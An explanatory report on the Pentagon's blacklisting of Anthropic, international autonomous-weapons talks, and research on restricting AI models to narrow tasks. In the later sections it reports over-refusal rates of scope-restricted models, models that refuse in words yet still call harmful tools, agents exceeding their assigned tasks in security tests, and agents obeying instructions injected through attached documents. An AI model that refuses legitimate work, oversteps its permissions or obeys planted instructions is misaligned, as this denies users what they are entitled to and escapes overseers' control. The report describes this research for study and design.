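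The company had different reasons for the two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That objection would weaken as models improved, but his objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger, because he thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can already buy people's location records from data brokers. It has never had enough analysts to study everyone's movements, but a capable model could do much of that work.

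The exclusion protected only Americans. A French or Brazilian citizen worried about American surveillance would have gained nothing from it.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or the military's partners. Although that designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

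Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling Anthropic to cooperate.

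Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise a model, although none of the three was likely to use Claude in warfare.

The negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model and discussed working with the White House on it.

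### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and said it protected the same two red lines. The contract wording it published bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could change this part of the limit without OpenAI's consent. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but some outside analysts also found wide loopholes in the wording.

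xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, despite concerns within the government about the chatbot's security, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay critical of the industry.

Google signed the deal in late April. A research scientist who left Google DeepMind over it published an account in 2026. He had campaigned against the deal, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check his reports of private conversations. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He sent them a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says experts in military and surveillance law had praised, but nothing came of it. In his judgement, the restrictions Google accepted are weaker than OpenAI's and do not effectively bar autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

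About 250 of the researcher's colleagues signed a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop any deal that crossed the red lines. The New York Times also reported on the petition, so the researcher is not the only source for it. A much larger protest in 2018 had ended Google's part in Project Maven. The researcher had concluded early on that losing a hundred ordinary engineers would not change the company's decision and that only a few hard-to-replace people could change it, but none of them stopped the deal.

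### Who should decide

The government's case starts from the principle, which few people dispute, that in a democracy elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

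This argument is also practical. If every supplier had its own rules, a commander might have to know which company's model was in which system before giving an order. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and another company might forbid uses that most voters support. Companies could also add more rules. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

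Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and had based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, the company's lawyer argued that if the government did not trust Claude, it could simply stop buying it.

The government's argument would be strongest against a supplier that could interfere during a military operation. Michael's memo justifying the designation claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during one. The government later backed away from this claim, since nobody disputed that the company has no access to delivered models. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The company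 may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably take this to mean that the military had to ask permission.

The argument is weaker against conditions that both sides accept before a contract begins, because the Pentagon is free to refuse them. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the conditions would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who has the authority to set them.

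"All lawful uses" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful in military and intelligence work, often in secret. Congress could settle both questions by writing the limits into law, which would also answer the government's complaint about unelected company executives.

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have depended on leaks, the press or people who worked with the system to learn whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. One of Michael's grievances was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. The Pentagon treated such questions as a sign of hostility, though they were one of the few ways Anthropic could have learned of a breach.

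### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation in March. "If the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command", she wrote, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

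On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the designation in this case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, whose workings are also opaque, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin struck down the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

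The second designation rests on a 2018 law that covers risks from any person, not only an adversary. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to it and in April refused to suspend it during an active military conflict. The court weighed interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

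On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

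Katsas's worry applies more to how Anthropic trains Claude than to the contract. A contract clause cannot make software stop, but a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse a legitimate one, as happened in 2025 when a federal health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Deleting the two exclusions from the contract would not change the model's training, however, and rival models can refuse requests too. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

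Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

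The second designation remains in force and keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. It planned to finish the move by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

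Anthropic kept its two limits, but they now apply to a model that the Pentagon is replacing. Even under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can choose a supplier with fewer conditions. One company therefore cannot set a limit for the military while competitors are willing to sell, though it can decide what its own model is for. If Anthropic wins in the full court, however, other suppliers could refuse a use and risk only the contract.

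### Banning autonomous weapons or requiring human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some navies have used such weapons for decades, including automatic ship guns that can shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot.

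Few governments want a total ban on autonomous weapons, because it would cover that gun. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Armed forces could use others under conditions such as limits on the targets, area and length of an attack, and people would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Many states favour this combination of banning some uses and requiring human control.

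Human control is the harder part to define. If software proposes 120 targets in an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer has 30 seconds per target and may do little more than press a button. Another officer might study a single area for a day and then release a drone to attack any tank it finds there within an hour. The second officer doesn't approve each strike but may understand far better than the first what the weapon will do.

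American policy, set out in a Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human "control". The directive also requires a senior review of some systems before the military develops and uses them. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the military can use them to defend a ship, but the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

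Support for negotiating a treaty is broad. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block them. The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the main chance to begin formal negotiations. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) asked beforehand whether it would be another missed opportunity.

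Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from Russia and the United States. On the morning of 21 November, after the conference had overrun, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that an expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

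States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them could still stigmatize autonomous weapons and restrict its members, but it would not cover some of the armed forces most able to build them.

Verification would be difficult even if every country joined a treaty. An inspector who opened a drone would find a camera, a radio and a computer, whether a person chose its targets or the software did. The owner could also switch between the two with a software update after the inspector left. Physical limits are easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a gun is bolted to a ship or that a drone carries only enough fuel for an hour.

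After an attack, investigators could use a tamper-resistant log to see who approved a target, when, and with what information. But the owner would have to keep the log and hand it over, and armies rarely share such records with their enemies. The convention has no inspectors who could demand them. For now, states that review new weapons for compliance with the laws of war do so themselves and seldom publish the results. Outside investigators mostly have to rely on wreckage, videos and witnesses, from which they may learn what a weapon hit but not whether a person chose it.

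### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed on a much narrower limit, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is a political declaration, so either government can abandon it without leaving a treaty. It resembles the 1963 American and Soviet statements about orbital weapons, which came before the binding ban in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

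The statement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If an AI system gave a president the same warning with high confidence, and the president had only minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision but might not have much control over it.

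Nobody can check whether either country keeps to the statement. Inspectors would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, partly because an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. A government could show inspectors that two officers must turn keys to launch, but this would not prove that there is no other way to launch.

The incentives to cheat are weaker than they seem. A country might want automatic retaliation in case a surprise attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter for this, though most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Automatic retaliation deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that wanted deterrence would have to reveal that it had broken its promise not to automate launches. A government that automated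 launches only to react faster would not have this reason to disclose it.

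## How an AI system can be built to do only certain tasks

A bank that wants its assistant to answer questions about overdrafts but not skin rashes can choose what the model learns from, remove skills from a finished model, train the model to refuse some requests, or restrict the tools and data it can use. If the bank rents its model over the internet, it has to leave the first two to the supplier.

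### Training a model only on banking

The most obvious way to build a banking model is to train a small one only on banking documents. It would be cheap to run, and its training data would contain nothing about unrelated subjects such as skin. But customers don't write the way banking documents are written. Someone who loses a card in Lisbon the night before rent is due may explain this in two misspelt sentences, and a model needs a good deal of general knowledge to understand them.

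Narrow training can also fail if it leaves out simpler skills. In an experiment described in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), small neural networks learned a certain skill only if they also practised simpler ones.

Each network received a string of zeros and ones. The first four digits were switches, and the other 64 were data. Each switch had its own four positions in the data, which the network had to learn from examples. When only one switch was on, the network had to classify the number of ones in that switch's four positions as odd or even. When all four switches were on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions combined.

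The 16-position task represents the narrow skill that somebody wants. It is very hard to learn directly because knowing only part of the rule doesn't help. A network that had found 15 of the positions would still be right only half the time, since the last digit is as likely to be a one as a zero. The four-position tasks make the rule easier to learn. If the numbers of ones in the four groups are 3, 2, 1 and 1, then three groups have an odd count, so the total must be odd too. A network that can already tell whether each group's count is odd or even only has to combine four answers.

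Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of all five tasks, and 27 learned the 16-position task within two billion examples. Those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the 16-position task alone, none learned it within two billion examples, even though every example was of that task, instead of one in five. Networks with two internal layers also learned the mix faster and more reliably than networks with one, which fits the idea that a network solves the small tasks in one layer and combines the answers in the next.

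The puzzle's inventors admit that it is contrived, and nobody knows how much banking work resembles it. They also point out that a self-driving car does not need to be trained on a vast collection of text. But the result may help explain why general models do so well at narrow jobs, and why companies that want a specialised model usually adapt a general one.

### Leaving one subject out

A supplier could instead train a model on almost everything but leave out the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, because they wanted a safeguard that would last in models whose weights anyone can download. Their tests used facts that are harmless in themselves but close to the dangerous kind, such as facts about laboratory work with viruses.

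The filtering began with a list of telltale words, which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program searched every candidate document for these words. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. A small model, trained partly on experts' examples, could then classify the remaining documents as safe or unsafe to keep.

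The team tried a strict filter and a milder one. The strict filter dropped everything the word list caught, without using the small model. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents for the main phase of training and 9 per cent for the final phase. The milder filter used the small model in the final phase and so dropped only 5 per cent of the documents there. Running the small model took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

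The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The team had to take care in measuring what the models did not know. In a public test with four answers per question, always picking the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time. The team therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format in which a model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

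The main advantage of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The researchers also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business with no harmful intent might do with its own documents. This quickly undid a rival safeguard but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

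However, a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A banking model trained without medical texts could likewise make reasonably good use of a medical leaflet that a customer pasted in. Adding another safeguard helped with this problem, though no combination the team tried withstood every attack. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would work better than teaching them none. It brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

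A company that supplies its own model can benefit from the model's ability to use new text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts.

A bank would find it harder to decide what to leave out of the training data, because an assistant that knew no medicine might mishandle questions about sick pay, travel insurance or a payment to a clinic. The supplier also has to decide what to filter out before training, and training a leading model costs far too much to repeat for each customer. Filtering therefore suits knowledge that hardly anyone should get from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. It is less suited to everyday medical knowledge, because another bank using the same model may sell health insurance.

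### Cutting skills out of a finished model

Another approach is to start with a general model and remove whatever the bank does not need. An engineer can prune the network, which means deleting parts of it, such as individual neurons. The pruned network is usually then trained a little more to repair the damage. The main alternative for making a small model from a large one is distillation, in which a new network is trained to imitate the large one's outputs.

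Pruning would be easy if a network used separate neurons for banking and medicine. Michaud and colleagues tested this with networks that had learned two unrelated families of their digit puzzles. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, hoping to remove the ability to solve the other. But even when they deleted as many as they could without ruining the skill they wanted to keep, the networks often regained some of the unwanted skill after a little more training. How much the two skills overlapped depended heavily on the random numbers each network had started with.

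Nothing in ordinary training keeps a network's skills separate, so the same neuron can end up serving several. The researchers separated the skills more cleanly by training the networks further on the wanted puzzles, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's connections towards zero unless they are needed for those puzzles. They could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning.

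They next compared pruning with distillation and with training a new network from scratch, on the task of recognising only even handwritten digits. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer than either of the others. Only heavy pruning could reliably reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 neurons in the internal layers.

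The experiment closest to the bank's case used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and tested how well it could be narrowed to predicting text in Python code files. For a given size and amount of training data, a pruned model again did better than one distilled or trained from scratch, assuming somebody had already trained the general model. Oddly, after some repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. So the model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons to keep, or at least none that the researchers' method could find.

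The researchers showed that pruning can make a general language model smaller while keeping its skill at Python, but they did not test what else the pruned model could do. A bank would also need to know that the model had lost its medical knowledge. The researchers note that their way of choosing neurons was simple, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

Unlearning methods leave the network at its full size and try to suppress what it knows about a subject. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes scrambled on the unwanted subject and stays the same on everything else. This costs far less than training a new model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering when the prompt contained only the question, and better when it also contained the answer. But training on encyclopedia text quickly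 undid it, which suggests that it had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Circuit breaking may still be good enough for a bank that runs the model on its own computers and lets nobody else change the weights, provided the bank repeats its tests after every update.

### Teaching a model to decline

Most businesses try to make a model refuse requests outside its job, rather than change what it knows. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a model built into clinical research software to explain how the software works. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could break the rules on medical advice.

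Making the assistant stricter tends to reduce wrong answers but increase wrong refusals of proper banking questions, so a bank has to measure both.

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM (2024) made an early systematic comparison of methods for restricting small open models to certain tasks. In one trial, they permitted six kinds of language work, including summarising articles and judging whether a review was favourable, and trained the model to refuse mathematics and simple programming. They also tested it on forbidden requests of kinds not included in this training, such as writing a recipe. The table gives the average results for one model, Mistral-7B.

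| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Familiar forbidden requests wrongly accepted | Unfamiliar forbidden requests wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Training on example answers and refusals | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| A separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 19% | 0% | 9% |

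Models trained on example answers and refusals almost never refused a permitted request, but they answered most of the forbidden requests that were unlike their examples. A bank's assistant trained to refuse only math and programming requests might still answer questions about rashes. Yunis and colleagues found that this method worked much better with more varied examples of what to refuse. They recommend it, or the separate classifier, as a starting point for anyone who can collect such examples. Circuit breaking worked relatively well even when the examples varied little, but it was hard to set up, and small changes in training could spoil it. Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

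The results also depended on which tasks the researchers permitted. When they permitted mathematics and programming and forbade the language tasks, circuit breaking let through only 4 per cent of the unfamiliar requests but refused 16 per cent of the permitted ones.

Newer models follow written instructions much better. *OffTopicEval* gave each model the rules for 21 different assistants, one of them a bank's, and asked it proper questions, plainly irrelevant ones, and irrelevant ones disguised to look relevant. Its conclusion that every model fell well short applies to the 20 open-weight models. Among the closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly refused 5 per cent of the proper questions in English and answered 1 per cent or fewer of the irrelevant ones, disguised or not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused almost no proper questions and answered about 5 per cent of the irrelevant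 ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 did nearly as well on the plainly irrelevant questions but answered 37 per cent of the disguised ones. Meta's Llama-3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, answered 96 per cent of the disguised ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

A bank that picks a cheaper model can get an assistant that answers far more off-topic questions, even with the same instructions. In a smaller test of the benchmark's banking assistant, the version that ran on Microsoft's Phi-4 wrongly refused 6 per cent of banking questions. It also wrongly answered 5 per cent of plainly irrelevant questions and 34 per cent of disguised ones. The version on Ministral, a smaller model, refused 20 per cent of banking questions and answered every disguised question.

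Stronger wording can help a model refuse disguised questions, but it can also make the model refuse proper ones. The researchers tried adding a reminder after each question to go back to the original instructions. With it, Llama-3.3 refused 85 per cent of the disguised questions instead of 4 per cent and still accepted nearly all the proper ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37 to 94 per cent, but the share of proper questions it accepted fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

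The same trade-off appears when a model must refuse some requests about a subject but answer others. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a model refuse requests for targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals raised the share of manipulation requests it refused from 9 to 85 per cent. But it also raised wrongful refusals from 2 to 74 per cent on a standard test of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

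López-Ávila and colleagues reduced wrongful refusals by training on pairs of similar requests, one within the assistant's scope and one outside it. On a separate test made of such pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while correct refusals fell only from 92 to 88 per cent. For the bank, a pair might be "Does my travel insurance cover this rash?" and "What should I put on this rash?" Somebody would have to write or check many such pairs, which would force the bank to decide what it wants the assistant to answer.

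The bank's task would be simpler if it needed examples only of what it permits. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a gate that needs only such examples, described in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. A model processes a request in a series of layers. Their program translates the activity in each layer into features that people can often interpret, such as a concept or a style of writing, and keeps the ten strongest. It learns from permitted requests which features in one layer usually follow which features in the layer before. A request that produces unusual sequences gets a high score, and the gate can reject it or send it to another assistant.

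In one analysis, Shaheen and Mendelson compared texts from inside and outside the permitted subject. A score based on single layers ranked the outside text as stranger about 84 per cent of the time, and taking account of how features follow each other raised this to about 92 per cent. The gate found it much harder to reject texts that resembled the permitted ones. It did especially badly with the smaller of the two models they tried on 150 closely defined kinds of customer request, including banking questions. They think the features were too coarse to tell so many kinds apart. This is a serious weakness for a bank because the hard cases are questions that sound like banking.

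### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

An assistant is an agent if it can act through other programs, for example to make payments or change records. Teaching an agent to decline in words may not stop it from acting. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that models could refuse a harmful request in writing and still call a tool to carry it out. When the researchers trained six models on written refusals alone, the rate of harmful tool calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in three of them, and these three still made at least 95 per cent of the harmless calls. Two others stopped using tools even for harmless requests, and the sixth produced garbled, repeated calls.

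A limit on what an AI system can do is safer when it is enforced outside the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes an airline's support agent that can look up tickets and give refunds but cannot access the internet or run code. If the airline never connects a tool, the agent cannot use it, whatever the model writes. Similarly, a bank that uses separate agents for payments and common questions, as in *Banking Done Right*, can give only the payment agent access to money.

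But the payment agent can still do more than most requests require. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents went beyond the tasks their testers had set, so giving an agent a task does not by itself keep the agent within it.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose adjusting an agent's permissions for every request. Suppose a company's agent has a login that lets it read, export, create and delete records, and an employee asks it to show this month's records and point out anything odd. A gateway, a program between the agent and the records, turns the request into a short-lived certificate that permits only reading and summarising this month's records. The gateway then hides the export and delete tools from the model.

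The gateway also checks each call before carrying it out. Only the employee's own message can authorise an action, so if the model follows an instruction in an attached document to export everything, the gateway blocks the call. It also checks the details, so a call to create an entry for 2,350 should fail if the employee asked for 23.50.

A certificate can only take permissions away, so even if a model misreads the request and writes a bad certificate, the agent never gets more access than its login already had. But the agent stays within the request only if the certificate describes the request correctly, and models often got this wrong. In a test, three open-weight models identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the exact records it should cover in only 18 to 58 per cent.

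Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system with the same three models on tasks they had written. The system completed no unsafe action in the 198 trials where the request was ambiguous or something was meant to mislead the agent. It did accept 40 unsafe actions as drafts, which wait for a person's approval, and a tired employee might approve some of them. In 24 of the 40, the model had tried to create an entry that went beyond what the user had asked for.

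The absence of completed unsafe actions is weaker evidence for the certificates than it looks, because the gateway sits on top of older controls that already turn risky actions into drafts. In a separate trial without language models, no unsafe actions were completed with the older controls alone either. The certificates' contribution in that trial was to hide dangerous tools and reject calls that did not match the request.

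The restrictions made the system much less useful. It finished none of the 108 trials with harmless requests outright. It turned 36 into drafts for approval, and most of the rest failed because the model had called a tool incorrectly. Zhu and Wang calculated from their records that a stricter check would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the harmless drafts from 36 to 15. The system could also be slow. With the slowest model, one trial in twenty took about 50 seconds or longer.

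Better models should make fewer faulty calls, so these figures probably overstate the burden on a bank that uses a leading model. Even so, the bank might reserve such checks for large transfers and account closures, where customers expect some delay. Tool permissions also don't stop the model from answering the question about the rash, because answering a medical question requires no tool.

### Cars that drive only in certain conditions

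A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers design it to drive itself, which can include the type of road, the area, the speed, the weather and the time of day. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, at first worked only in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. When those conditions ended, it alerted the driver to take over, and it stopped the car if the driver did not respond.

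An operational design domain is a scope limit only if the car enforces it. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on the company's Autopilot system, hit a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had let him use Autopilot in ways that broke Tesla's own guidance. That guidance was a purpose limit, much like a bank's terms of use. The board recommended that carmakers add a scope limit, with built-in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

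Cars are easier to limit than the bank's assistant because instruments can usually measure speed, position and rain. A program has to judge whether a customer's question is about banking, since no instrument can measure that. The bank can set firm limits on things a computer can check, such as which accounts an agent may open and how much money it may move, and accept that limits on conversation will be less reliable.

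An AI system can also hand over to a person, as an automated car hands over to its driver. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a support assistant that watches for signs that a customer is vulnerable and can direct them to a specialist team by telephone. Its filters also block requests for products it is not authorized to handle, and its builders tested the filters on thousands of hostile and harmless messages. Another filter blocks any message that is not in English. This rule is easy for a computer to apply, but it may turn away customers who badly need the specialist team.

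## Whether specialised AI is better than general AI

Narrowing an AI system takes work and usually makes it less useful, so anyone who proposes it should say what the narrower system does better. People favour specialised AI for different reasons, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. Some think engineers can test it properly, and some fear losing control of a powerful general system. Others expect specialised systems to do better work for the same money, or worry that general systems will give a few companies too much power.

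How specialised a system looks also depends on how one describes its job. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media site. One could describe its job as social media, translation or predicting the next word. They choose to measure specialisation by counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By this measure, a program that only recommends videos is specialised even if it contains trillions of weights.

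### Testing a system that has one job

An engineer can test a program that reads postcodes by giving it a million envelopes with known postcodes, but nobody could draw up an equivalent test for a system that is supposed to do whatever people ask. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this argument in 2024 against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they want researchers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems instead. Bender and Hanna, who host a podcast critical of the AI industry, cite a shorter version of the objection, that AGI is "unscoped technology" and so cannot be a valid engineering goal.

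El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the argument by pointing to how programmers build large software. Programmers divide it into modules, each with one job and a written specification, and test each module separately. One module, SHA-256, turns any file into a short fingerprint and does nothing else. Cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it. A module with one job also needs few permissions, so an attacker who takes over a translation program won't necessarily gain access to the webcam.

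SHA-256 is an unusually easy case, because anyone can calculate the right answer for any file. Translation is also a single task, but nobody can write down what makes every translation correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this and say much the same about drafting emails and moderating hate speech. Some tasks would need a specification too long to write, and for others people disagree about the right result. The researchers suggest specifying who decides instead. In WeBuildAI, a program for allocating donated food, the donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity in charge all have a say. Sharing the decision is a sensible way to settle a disputed rule, but it does not give a tester a list of right answers.

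A single job can also require very broad knowledge. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that fairly small AI systems can drive a car with reasonable reliability, but that making them safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may run after it, and a tester would have to think of thousands of such cases.

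Sometimes people can check an AI system's answer without examining the system itself. If a general model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small specialised program can verify every step, whatever else the model can do. But most answers are not in a form that a program can verify. A doctor cannot tell at once whether a tumour detector is right about a new scan, although the hospital can test the detector beforehand on thousands of old scans from patients whose diagnosis it already knows. The case for specialisation is strong when people have to rely on such tests.

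El-Mhamdi and colleagues also complain that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones, as if a family doctor had more freedom to operate on an eye than an eye surgeon. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that turns a general model into a hiring tool will have the same duties as one that built the tool from scratch. The comparison fits better when a manager pastes CVs into a general assistant without telling anyone.

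### Autonomy, generality and capability together

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great capability. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it can only play moves, so it cannot stop anyone from switching it off. A self-driving car acts by itself but cannot write software or persuade anyone. A chatbot may know about every subject but does nothing until somebody asks. A system with all three properties could pursue a goal by any means a clever person could use, and Aguirre doubts that people could control one far more capable than themselves.

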